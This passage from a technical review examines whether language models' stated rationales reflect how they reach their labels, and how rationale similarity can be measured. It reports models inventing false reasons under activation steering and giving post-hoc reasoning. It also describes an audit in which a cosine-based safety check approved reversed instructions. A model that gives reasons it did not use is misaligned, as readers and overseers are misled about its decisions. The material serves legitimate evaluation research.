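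The steering experiment provides more direct evidence about the rationale. While the model wrote, the study added a multiple of $w$ to the activation at each position:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

Steering often flipped the model's answer, and the study then examined the reasoning that came with the flipped answers. Some of this reasoning was confabulated, using a false premise to support the new answer. For example, the model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the premises remained true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A reader model would catch many of these faulty inferences, but it would pass the confabulated rationales because their false premises support the label.

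Steering shows that these models can invent reasons for an answer imposed on them, but not how often they do so without steering. It acted on the words of the final answer as well as on the reasoning, so part of the effect may come from directly making "yes" or "no" more likely. In the one model trained specifically to reason at length, the probe could partly predict the answer, but steering rarely changed it.

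Reading activations is also a poor substitute for editing the item. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions, and asked it whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually covered the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the relation between them. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

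### Noise and shared inputs

When a model gives its label before its rationale, deleting the rationale cannot change the label. Researchers can still test whether related processes produce the two. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, proposed two ways to do this and tried them on a T5 model with 220 million parameters, trained to give an answer followed by an explanation.

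The first adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. As the noise grows, the labels start to change. If the rationales come from the same process as the labels, they should deteriorate at about the same noise level. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored a rationale's quality by how much it helped another model find the correct answer. This measure resembles the gain $\Delta$ but uses the correct labels instead of the first model's.

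On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy fell most steeply as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. One question asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it repeated fragments of the question and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger".

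As the example shows, this kind of agreement is only weak evidence that labels and rationales are connected. At that level of noise the model can no longer read the question, so both would fail even if unrelated processes produced them. A mismatch would be more informative, because if the labels changed while the rationales stayed the same, the two could hardly be closely connected.

The second test compares which words matter to each output. For an input word with vector $x_i$, its importance to the label is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in $x_i$ would alter the model's score $\ell$ for the label it chose:

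$$a_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, \ell \right\rVert_1$$

The same calculation with the scores of the rationale's words gives the importance of $x_i$ to the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words that mattered most to the label and retrained the model. The quality of its rationales fell more than it did after removing random words. Removing the words that mattered most to the rationale also lowered the accuracy of the labels more than random removal did.

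Wiegreffe and colleagues call the properties they measure necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In the bus post, for example, the phrase "Love how" might decide the label while the rationale describes the clash. The word "Love" would matter to both, so the two sets of important words would overlap even though the rationale gave the wrong reason.

The same paper examined an alternative, which is to hide the item from the second stage so that the label must depend on the rationale. This works only if the rationale contains everything the second stage needs. With human-written rationales, a model that saw only the rationale was 97.7 per cent accurate on natural language inference, compared with 98.7 per cent when it also saw the item. On the harder version of the commonsense questions, the figures were 68.6 and 80.8 per cent. People who explain an answer assume that their reader has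 seen the question, so hiding it from the second stage can reduce accuracy considerably.

### Editing the evidence in an image

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, measured coherence and dependence in the same models. Four small vision-language models had to decide whether an image persuasively conveys a message such as "Do not smoke". Each was tested in three conditions: without additional training, trained with rewards for correct labels only, and trained on rationales written by larger models that had been shown the correct label.

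Their "rationale-to-decision consistency" is what the preceding sections call coherence. GPT-5 saw only the rationale and decided whether it supported the verdict "persuasive", and the score is the share of cases in which this matched the model's label. GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with human annotators. A second measure, groundedness, is whether the image contains what the rationale describes. The judge for this was GPT-6 Astra, which was less reliable, with a balanced accuracy of 80.1 per cent against human judgements. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50.)

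The third measure, sensitivity, tests whether the evidence in the rationale matters to the label:

1. GPT-5 turns the rationale into an instruction to weaken the visual evidence it cites, and an image editor carries out the instruction.
2. The model receives the edited image with the same message $m$ and the same prompt.
3. The test compares the probability of the original label $\hat{y}$ for the original image $I$ and the edited image $I'$:

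$$\Delta_{\text{sens}} = \log P(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid I', m)$$

The case scores 1 if $\Delta_{\text{sens}}$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. A tiny fall in probability therefore counts as much as a large one, even if the label doesn't flip. Scores changed little when Lee and colleagues required a fall of at least 0.1 on the logarithmic scale (about a tenth of the original probability), with none dropping by more than 3.5 points.

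Any edit to an image will move the probability slightly, so even if the cited evidence is irrelevant, editing it may lower the probability about half the time. Lee and colleagues therefore made two kinds of control edit, one random and one visible but designed to leave the image's persuasiveness unchanged. Averaged over all models and conditions, the edits based on rationales lowered the probability in 66.7 per cent of cases, compared with 46.1 per cent for the random edits and 49.1 per cent for the visible control edits. The cited evidence does matter more than arbitrary parts of the image, but the score should be compared with a baseline near 50 per cent rather than zero.

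The editing is also imperfect, so some low scores will reflect failed edits. Human annotators compared 180 edited images with their originals and reached a majority verdict on 175. In 131 of these (74.9 per cent), the edit had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction.

The main results, in per cent, are averages over five random seeds.

| Measure | Condition | Qwen | Phi | Gemma | LLaVA | Average |
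|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Untrained | 68.8 | 67.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| | Rewarded for labels | 86.8 | 73.7 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 67.6 |
| | Trained on rationales | 81.9 | 73.6 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Consistency (coherence) | Untrained | 96.0 | 97.2 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 90.3 |
| | Rewarded for labels | 96.2 | 96.0 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| | Trained on rationales | 99.1 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
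| Sensitivity | Untrained | 82.1 | 75.4 | 63.4 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| | Rewarded for labels | 68.9 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| | Trained on rationales | 70.0 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 57.2 | 65.7 |

Training on rationales raised average coherence from 90.3 to 99.1 per cent but lowered average sensitivity from 75.1 to 65.7. Lee and colleagues write that all four models were most sensitive without this training, but by their own figures Gemma's sensitivity rose with it, from 63.4 to 69.3.

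The fall in the average sensitivity score probably overstates how much the influence of the cited evidence changed, because the models reacted less to edits of any kind after training on rationales. In the control results, averaged over the four models, irrelevant edits lowered the probability in 54.4 per cent of cases before training and 46.7 per cent after it. Subtracting these figures from the sensitivity scores leaves 20.7 points before training and 19.0 after. On this calculation, the cited evidence influenced the labels about as much after training as before, even though training made the rationales fit the labels almost perfectly.

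Lee and colleagues suggest that the training rationales list many visual details, some of them minor, and the trained models learned to do the same. This would improve groundedness, since the details are in the image, but dilute the evidence that decides the label.

Coherence and sensitivity diverged further on ambiguous items. Lee and colleagues ran two of the models on 246 pairs of images and messages on which four human annotators had split evenly. After training on rationales, coherence was 98.0 per cent for Qwen and 99.0 per cent for Gemma, much as on the clearer items. Sensitivity fell from 74.6 to 51.9 per cent for Qwen and from 69.4 to 50.6 per cent for Gemma, close to what the control edits had produced on the main test set. The cited evidence therefore had little measurable influence on the label. The label may depend on several cues, so that weakening the cited one makes little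 difference, or the rationale may cite a cue that didn't affect the label. The experiment used a single random seed and can't distinguish between these explanations. The result matters because people are most likely to consult a rationale when an item is ambiguous.

A model can cite evidence that affects its prediction even when it has been given the answer in advance. The larger models were given the correct label when they wrote the training rationales. Lee and colleagues edited the evidence in those rationales and showed the edited versions to the same models. The probability of the label fell in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 53.5 per cent for irrelevant edits.

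Even a high sensitivity score wouldn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote, because the test changes the image, not the rationale. The cited evidence may also affect the label without being the main reason for it.

### How asking for a rationale changes the label

All of these tests examine the label a model gives when it must also give a reason, which may differ from the label it would give otherwise. In the persuasion study, the untrained models either answered yes or no directly or first wrote a rationale about whether the image was persuasive. Writing the rationale first lowered balanced accuracy from 65.2 to 56.9 per cent for Phi, from 61.7 to 55.2 for Gemma and from 63.2 to 61.9 for Qwen. It raised LLaVA's from 50.6 to 52.0, but LLaVA called nearly every image persuasive under both prompts.

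These are net changes. If one wrong label becomes right and one right label becomes wrong, accuracy stays the same although two labels have changed. The request therefore probably affected more labels than the fall in accuracy suggests.

Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy partly to a shortcut in which the model labels an image persuasive merely because it shows something related to the message. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model cited a coffee machine. The shortcut appeared in 64.6 per cent of Phi's rationales for "persuasive" labels but in only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's. Gemma's accuracy still fell by 6.5 points, so something else must have contributed.

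In the code-review study, GPT-4o gave its verdict before the explanation, so only the request for an explanation could have made it reject more correct programs. In the persuasion study, the rationale came first, so both the request and the rationale itself may have contributed to the result.

### What training on rationales does

Training can strengthen the effect of a rationale on the label. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. Another model, which was shown the correct outcomes, had written the training rationales, and a clinical expert rated them highly. Across 504 training and sampling configurations, models trained to output only the label reached a mean AUC of 0.734, compared with 0.604 for models trained to write a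 free-form rationale first and 0.592 for models trained to write a step-by-step rationale first.

A follow-up experiment changed only the order. It used the same rationales, but placed them after the label for one group of models.

| Training target | AUC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

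Performance recovered once the label no longer followed the rationale. The likely reason is that the model had learned to infer the label from rationales written with access to the correct answer, but in use it had to rely on its own rationales, which might support the wrong label. In these models, the label apparently did depend on the rationale, and this made the predictions worse.

This finding about training doesn't carry over to models that are only prompted. Without training, asking for reasoning hardly changed the mean AUC, which was 0.552 without reasoning and 0.563 with it.

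Shi and colleagues found a related pattern in text classification. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 over five tasks when trained on labels alone, 68.1 when trained to give the label and then the rationale, and 61.3 when the rationale came first. They attribute much of the drop to length. A rationale has many more words than a label, so when training weights every word equally, the model learns too little about the label. The average of 77.0 mentioned earlier came from a method that scored the label and the rationale separately. Length can't explain the dementia results, where models trained to give the label first, followed by the same long rationales, did at least about as well as those trained on labels alone.

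### Harder tasks

The usual reply is that written reasoning does affect the answer when a model can't solve the task without writing out the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* supports this, since early commitment to an answer was rare on its multi-step problems.

Other evidence supports this. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the logical deduction task had both the largest gain from reasoning and the weakest probes. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4 per cent of these problems correctly without reasoning and 89.6 per cent with it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, writing a rationale first lowered the performance of smaller models and raised that of larger ones, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

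Some details fit the reply less well. Gemma 2 2B had the weakest probe of all on logical deduction, at 0.688, yet reasoning didn't improve its accuracy. The weak probe may only mean that the model was bad at the task. Deleting the reasoning also changed no more than 20 per cent of correct answers on logical deduction for any of the five models. If Gemma 2 9B had fallen back to its accuracy without reasoning, it would have lost at least 27 per cent of its correct answers. With samples of 50, this gap could be chance, but the deletion test doesn't clearly support the reply.

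A gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused it. On the anachronism task, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 75.2 to 87.0 per cent when it reasoned first, but the probe predicted its final answers almost perfectly before it had written a word. The prompt that asked for reasoning included worked examples with reasoning, while the other prompt's examples had only answers. The reasoning prompt may therefore have improved the answers by itself, before the model wrote any reasoning.

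Many labelling jobs resemble the social acceptability task more than logical deduction. For example, a content moderator often has to decide whether a short piece of text breaks a norm. On the social acceptability task, reasoning changed accuracy by less than three points for every model, and the probe could predict the answer with an AUC of at least 0.993 before the reasoning began.

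## How can the similarity of two rationales be measured?

A good measure of rationale consistency would score two rationales high when they state the same reason in different words, and low when they state opposite reasons in nearly the same words. The two rationales for the bus post and an invented reversal of one of them make a small test case.

| | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | The writer professes to love the extra walking right after reporting a cancelled bus. The praise clashes with the event. | sarcastic |
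| B | Nobody welcomes a cancelled bus, so the enthusiasm about walking is ironic. | sarcastic |
| Reversed B | The writer welcomes a cancelled bus, so the enthusiasm about walking is sincere. | non-sarcastic |

### Counting shared words

*Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J = \frac{|W_1 \cap W_2|}{|W_1 \cup W_2|}$$

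A has 17 distinct words and B has 12. They share five ("the", "a", "cancelled", "bus" and "walking") out of 24 distinct words in total, so $J = 5/24 = 0.21$. B and its reversal share 10 out of 14, so $J = 0.71$. Two opposite arguments therefore score far higher than two that agree. A is even slightly closer to the reversal (6/23, or 0.26) than to B, because A and the reversal both contain the word "writer".

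Apart from "the" and "a", every word that A and B share comes from the post. Most rationales about this post will mention the bus and the walking, whatever they conclude, so these topic words raise the score even for pairs that disagree. A difference in length also limits the score. A text with 12 distinct words can't score above 0.5 against one with 24, even if the longer text contains every word of the shorter one.

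The pattern in the bus example is common, because people can reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but have to replace most of its words to restate it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this in short instructions for software and clinical work. Natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original instruction, and faithful rewrites had about 0.06.

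### Matching words by meaning

*BERTScore* gives credit for related words as well as identical ones. A language model represents each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) as a vector that depends on the words around it. The procedure then finds the closest counterpart in A for each word in B, and the closest counterpart in B for each word in A. If A is the reference text, the average similarity over B's words is the precision and the average over A's words is the recall:

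$$P = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \max_{a \in A} a \cdot b \qquad R = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} a \cdot b \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Taking B as the reference would swap precision and recall but leave $F_1$ unchanged. Here are the matches for B's seven content words, with made-up similarity values.

| Word in B | Closest word in A | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | writer | 0.86 |
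| welcomes | love | 0.90 |
| cancelled | cancelled | 0.97 |
| bus | bus | 0.97 |
| enthusiasm | praise | 0.91 |
| walking | walking | 0.97 |
| ironic | clashes | 0.88 |

The precision is 0.92. If the recall is 0.90, $F_1$ is 0.91. That looks nearly perfect, but the poorest match in the table, between "nobody" and "writer", already scores 0.86. *Baseline rescaling* corrects for this by subtracting the average score $b$ of random sentence pairs:

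$$F_1' = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

With a baseline of 0.83, the score of 0.91 becomes 0.47.

BERTScore counts "praise" and "enthusiasm" as related, which Jaccard similarity can't do. But it is no better at detecting the reversal, because reversed B differs from B only in its opening and its last word, and every other word has an almost exact counterpart. "Ironic" and "sincere" also appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be fairly close. In the sarcasm study, Chen and colleagues measured rationale consistency as the average BERTScore $F_1$ over pairs of prompt variants.

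### Comparing whole rationales as vectors

An *embedding* represents a whole rationale as a single vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers or more. The encoder that produces it has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an encoder output only four numbers, three for what the text is about and one for which way it argues, rationale B might be $(0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2)$ and its reversal $(0.6, 0.6, 0.5, -0.2)$. Their cosine similarity is $0.93/1.01 = 0.92$, although they argue for opposite labels. Real embeddings don't separate topic and position this cleanly, but they also reflect topic more than position.

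*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested how text encoders handle negation, using the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human annotators had rated its similarity to a near-paraphrase at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both pairs 0.95. Cao then compared a larger collection of sentence pairs with automatically negated versions. Where annotators had rated a pair between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer than the other sentence in 51.57 per cent of cases, averaged over the encoders. For pairs rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer in 77.25 per cent of cases.

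A single "not" may affect measured similarity even less in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, where the cosine is 0.96 after the harmless addition of "very well" and 0.98 after a negation.

Despite these failures, some embeddings do contain information about negation. Frias audited a safety check that accepted a rewritten instruction if its cosine with the original was high enough. The check accepted all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. But when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best encoders distinguished them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, while the audited system's encoder performed at chance. Some encoders therefore represent the direction of an instruction, but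 in ordinary text differences in wording obscure it. The comparisons with equal overlap used only ten pairs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Rationales for opposite labels rarely differ by just one word, so tests on whole arguments are more relevant here. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three encoders could find arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. Of the arguments retrieved by the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 per cent were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Re-ranking the results with a second model, which read the claim and the argument together, only reduced this to 38.5 per cent.

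Additional training cut the wrong-side errors to 2 per cent. But on another set of arguments, the share that took the right side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent. Sparacino and colleagues partly fixed this with more varied training data. An encoder tuned to separate "sarcastic" from "non-sarcastic" rationales might likewise get worse at recognising which reason a rationale gives.

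### Longer texts can look more alike

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine between different comments at each length. Between 10 and 150 words, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with the encoder BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

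Length itself may not be the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes such effects to how encoders combine word vectors and to changes of subject within longer texts. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), which studied paragraphs and their paraphrases, found no link between length and embeddings strong enough to change cosine similarity materially.

The findings are compatible if length mostly raises the similarity of unrelated texts, since a paragraph and its paraphrase are already similar. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) gives an example that fits this explanation. The questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each question was repeated many times. An audit that compares two models could therefore find one more consistent only because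 it writes longer rationales.

### Checking what follows from what

*Two-way entailment* uses a natural language inference model to decide whether each rationale follows from the other. The score is the lower of the two probabilities:

$$E(A, B) = \min\left(p(A \Rightarrow B),\; p(B \Rightarrow A)\right)$$

In principle, this measure is sensitive to negation. Reversed B contradicts B, and a competent inference model should detect the contradiction despite the shared words.

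However, A and B would probably fail the two-way entailment test too. A doesn't entail B's general claim that nobody welcomes a cancelled bus, and B doesn't entail A's observation that the writer professes love for the walking right after reporting the cancellation. Two-way entailment tests whether texts are equivalent, and two statements of the same reason seldom are. Differences in length make this worse, because a brief rationale rarely entails a detailed one, even when the detailed one entails it. It makes more sense to count contradictions separately and treat one-way entailment as a partial match.

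Inference models also make mistakes on unfamiliar material. Frias tried one as a replacement for cosine similarity, and its AUC was 0.831 on the first set of instructions but 0.533 on a set written separately. The confidence interval for the 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have done no better than chance on the second set.

### Asking a judge model

Researchers can also give both rationales to a judge model and ask whether they make the same point. It helps to ask separately whether the rationales cite the same feature of the item and whether they count it towards the same label. B and its reversal both cite the writer's enthusiasm about walking, but draw opposite conclusions from it. The instructions also have to specify how to treat a rationale that gives the shared reason and adds another. Otherwise, longer rationales may score differently only because of how the judge happens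 to treat the extra reason.

A judge needs to be checked against human judgments on the exact question it will answer. In the persuasion study, Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for several tasks. It agreed with human annotators in 90 per cent of cases on whether a rationale treated the mere presence of a relevant object as persuasive. Its balanced accuracy was 78.2 per cent on whether the visual evidence supported the rationale's interpretation. These are different statistics, and both concern single rationales, so neither measures how well the same judge would compare two.

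### Extracting the reasons first

Another approach breaks each rationale into separate reasons before comparing anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, developed a method for this. (They are a different team from the authors of the sarcasm study.) Their aim was to explain why people disagree about labels, and they worked with the long reasoning that models write before an answer. The method has three steps:

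1. A language model extracts statements from the reasoning and marks each one as supporting or opposing a particular label.
2. Two other programs divide the original reasoning into clauses and similar units.
3. Each extracted statement gives way to the unit it most resembles, which removes paraphrases and inventions.

A trained annotator extracted statements by hand from ten pieces of reasoning in each of three datasets. Replacing the model's statements with original text increased the similarity to the annotator's statements. On natural language inference, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.81.

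Applied to the bus post, the method might produce the following.

| Rationale | Statement | Label | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The praise clashes with the event | sarcastic | supports |
| B | Nobody welcomes a cancelled bus | sarcastic | supports |
| Reversed B | The writer welcomes a cancelled bus | sarcastic | opposes |

If researchers match only statements with the same label and direction, B can't match its reversal, however many words the two share. They still need a judge or an embedding to decide whether statements from A and B express the same reason, so shared topic words can still inflate the score for statements with the same direction. A short rationale of 25 words may yield only one statement, and a single extraction error then changes the result completely. The method may also work less well for reasons against a label, because the researchers observed that models often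 reject a label in vague terms and support one more explicitly.

*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) lists the concepts relevant to a debate and records whether an argument is for (1), against (−1) or neutral (0) on each. Rationales represented this way could be compared without matching their text. For the bus post, the list could contain the cheerful words about walking and the word "again", with 1 for a feature given as evidence for "sarcastic" and −1 for one given as evidence against it. A and B would both be $(1, 0)$, and reversed B would be $(-1, 0)$. If the values are assigned correctly, length and wording don't affect the comparison, but it misses any reason that is not on the list.

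### Why a raw score has no meaning by itself

Whether a cosine similarity is high depends on the encoder. In Liu and Shu's sample of Reddit comments, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. If an audit reported an average cosine of 0.84 between rationales from different prompt variants, that would be below the random-pair average with DeBERTa but well above it with BGE or mpnet.

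The problem affects published findings. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the justifications that different models gave for scoring the same text with the same prompt. Depending on what the models were scoring, average cosine similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 and average Jaccard similarity from 0.15 to 0.31. For sentiment, the cosine was 0.69, although the scores correlated fairly well. The study concludes that the models' stated reasons differ substantially. That may be true, but A and B give the same reason for the same label, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.21, in the middle of the study's Jaccard range. It is also hard to call a cosine of 0.69 low without knowing how similar two justifications from the same model would be, or two justifications for different texts.

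### A ceiling and two floors

The similarity between rationales from reruns of the same prompt, $S_{\text{rerun}}$, is the natural upper limit for the similarity between rationales from reworded prompts. Models rarely produce the same rationale word for word unless their settings force them to, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to make the rationales more similar.

A floor shows how high the score would be if the rationales had nothing relevant in common. There are two useful ones:

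- *Different items, same label*. The rationale for the bus post is compared with the rationale for another post that the model labelled sarcastic. This floor captures the encoder's general level, the shared vocabulary of the task and the model's habits of phrasing.
- *Same item, opposite label*. The model argues that the bus post is sincere, and this rationale is compared with the one for "sarcastic". This floor also captures the words that any rationale about the post would contain.

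The normalised score places the similarity between prompt variants, $S_{\text{variant}}$, on a scale from the floor to the ceiling:

$$C = \frac{S_{\text{variant}} - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{rerun}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

If the variants score 0.84, the reruns 0.90 and the floor 0.72, then

$$C = \frac{0.84 - 0.72}{0.90 - 0.72} = 0.67$$

Rationales from reworded prompts are more similar than the floor, by two thirds of the margin for reruns of the same prompt. BERTScore can be rescaled in a similar way, but its ceiling is a perfect score of 1 instead of the similarity between reruns. Its floor is the similarity between random sentences, which have less in common than two rationales for the same task.

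The choice of floor can reverse the conclusion. Suppose rationales for different items score 0.72, and rationales for opposite labels on the same item score 0.84. With the opposite-label floor, an observed score of 0.84 gives a $C$ of zero. That score would reflect the item rather than the judgement, because the model produces equally similar text when it argues for the other label. The results should therefore include both floors.

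Several details can distort them:

- The variant and rerun scores should include only pairs with the same label (the *same-label filter*). Otherwise a changed label will also count as a changed reason.
- Label words should be masked in every rationale. If they aren't, opposite-label rationales may score lower merely because one contains "sarcastic" and the other "sincere".
- Reruns need the same temperature as the comparison between variants. At a temperature near zero, they may be almost identical, which raises the ceiling and makes the variants look worse.
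- The rationales in the floor should be as long as those in the comparison.

Liu and Shu's results show how much text length can affect measured similarity. An earlier study by Liu found that conservative Reddit users, unlike liberal ones, began to write more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 per cent of the difference between the groups remained.

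$C$ is also unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor. If reruns score 0.74 and the floor is 0.72, a change of 0.01 in the variant score moves $C$ by 0.5. The similarity measure then barely separates repeated reasons from unrelated ones, and using a different measure would help more than collecting more data.

### Ranking instead of scoring

A retrieval test avoids the encoder's arbitrary scale because it depends only on which texts are closest. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used each comment that a model gave with its score to search for comments on the same item from another run or another model. The comments had a median length of 11 words. Mean average precision, which is 1 if the right comments always rank first, was 0.92 to 0.95 for two runs of the same model. Between different models, it was 0.80 to 0.84 for comments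 on presidential actions and 0.74 to 0.80 for comments on reforms.

The two runs serve as the ceiling, and the competing comments on other items serve as the different-item floor. The study has no equivalent of the opposite-label floor. Topic words alone could be enough to match a comment to its counterpart, and according to the study they explain part of the success. Adding an opposite-label rationale for each item to the search would show whether it finds the same argument or only the same subject.

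The study also compared four similarity measures, one based on word frequencies and three on embeddings, and they ranked pairs of models in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise found that cosine similarity and BERTScore were highly consistent on written explanations. This agreement suggests that the choice of encoder matters little, but it can't rule out an error that the measures share, and shared topic words raise the score on all of them.

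### Reasons written with and without the label

In the persuasion study, Lee and colleagues tested whether seeing the correct labels had changed the content of the training rationales that the larger models wrote. They had the same models predict the label and write a rationale without seeing the correct label, kept the cases where the prediction was correct, and compared the two versions. This comparison is easy to misread without a floor for the similarity score.

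| Measure | Average similarity, per cent | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 91.6 | 89.7 to 94.5 |
| BERTScore $F_1$ | 91.8 | 90.2 to 93.3 |
| BERTScore $F_1$, rescaled | 51.4 | 42.0 to 60.4 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 40.3 | 30.3 to 50.4 |

The raw and rescaled BERTScores imply that random sentences would score about 83 per cent, which accounts for most of the 91.8. The cosine similarity of 91.6 has no such correction, and any two texts that describe the same image, discuss the same message and defend the same verdict will be similar. If two rationales written without the label also averaged 91.6, knowing the label would have made no measurable difference, whereas an average of 97 would mean it had made some. The 91.6 would also be weaker evidence that the rationales agree if rationales for the opposite verdict on the same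 image scored 88 than if they scored 60.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the label may have had limited influence on the content of the rationales. This conclusion applies only to the items they selected, which the models had labelled correctly unaided. The label could have the largest effect on the excluded items, where a model had to defend a label it would not have chosen.

### Similar reasons for different essay scores

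If cosine similarity tracked the judgement, rationales would become less similar as the scores they justify move apart. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), seven models and a certified human rater each scored 30 emails by American students of Chinese from 0 to 6 and gave rationales for their scores. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a model's rationale and the human's, with the number of emails in brackets.

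| Model | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) | 0.37 (4) |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) | 0.39 (4) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) | 0.57 (2) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) | 0.52 (4) |

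For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, although for Gemini 2.0 this rests on a single essay. The most similar pair of rationales in the study, with a cosine of 0.87, also justified scores one point apart. When the scores differed by two points, similarity fell for three of the four models with such cases and barely changed for Claude, but there were only 14 such comparisons. These figures contradict Hua and colleagues' statement that similarity was consistently higher when the scores matched.

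The scoring guidelines may explain this. They apply the same three criteria at every level (task completion, delivery and use of language), so rationales for a 3 and a 4 are likely to cover the same topics. The levels can also be close. Both 3 and 4 allow language errors that don't block the meaning, and only the description of a 3 adds that they are frequent. The researchers also removed common function words before computing the embeddings, using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", so "errors do not obscure meaning" and "errors obscure meaning" became the same text.

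## How much do labels and rationales change when the prompt is reworded?

Suppose a model labels 100 posts under three prompt variants. For 80 posts all three labels match, and for the other 20 one label differs from the other two. Label stability is 80 per cent if measured as the share of posts whose labels all match, 87 per cent as the average agreement between pairs of prompts, and 93 per cent as the share of labels that match the majority label for their post.

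| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setwise agreement | posts with the same label under every variant | 80.0% |
| Pairwise agreement | pairs of labels for the same post that match | 86.7% |
| Mode agreement | labels that match the most common label for their post | 93.3% |

*When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise and setwise agreement, while *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses mode agreement. Setwise agreement is the strictest, and it falls as the number of prompt variants grows because a single differing label makes a post count as inconsistent. If each variant independently departs from a post's usual label 5 per cent of the time, pairwise agreement on a two-label task is about 90 per cent for any number of variants. Setwise agreement drops from about 90 per cent with two variants to 66 per cent with eight, the number Kang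 and colleagues used. Setwise figures from studies with different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable.

Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification. *Sensitivity* is how much the predictions for an item change across rewordings, and it requires no correct labels. *Consistency* is how much predictions vary across rewordings between items of the same true class. Both can start from $p_i(c)$, the share of prompt variants under which item $i$ gets label $c$. With $K$ categories, normalised entropy is one way to express sensitivity:

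$$s_i = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{c} p_i(c) \log p_i(c)$$

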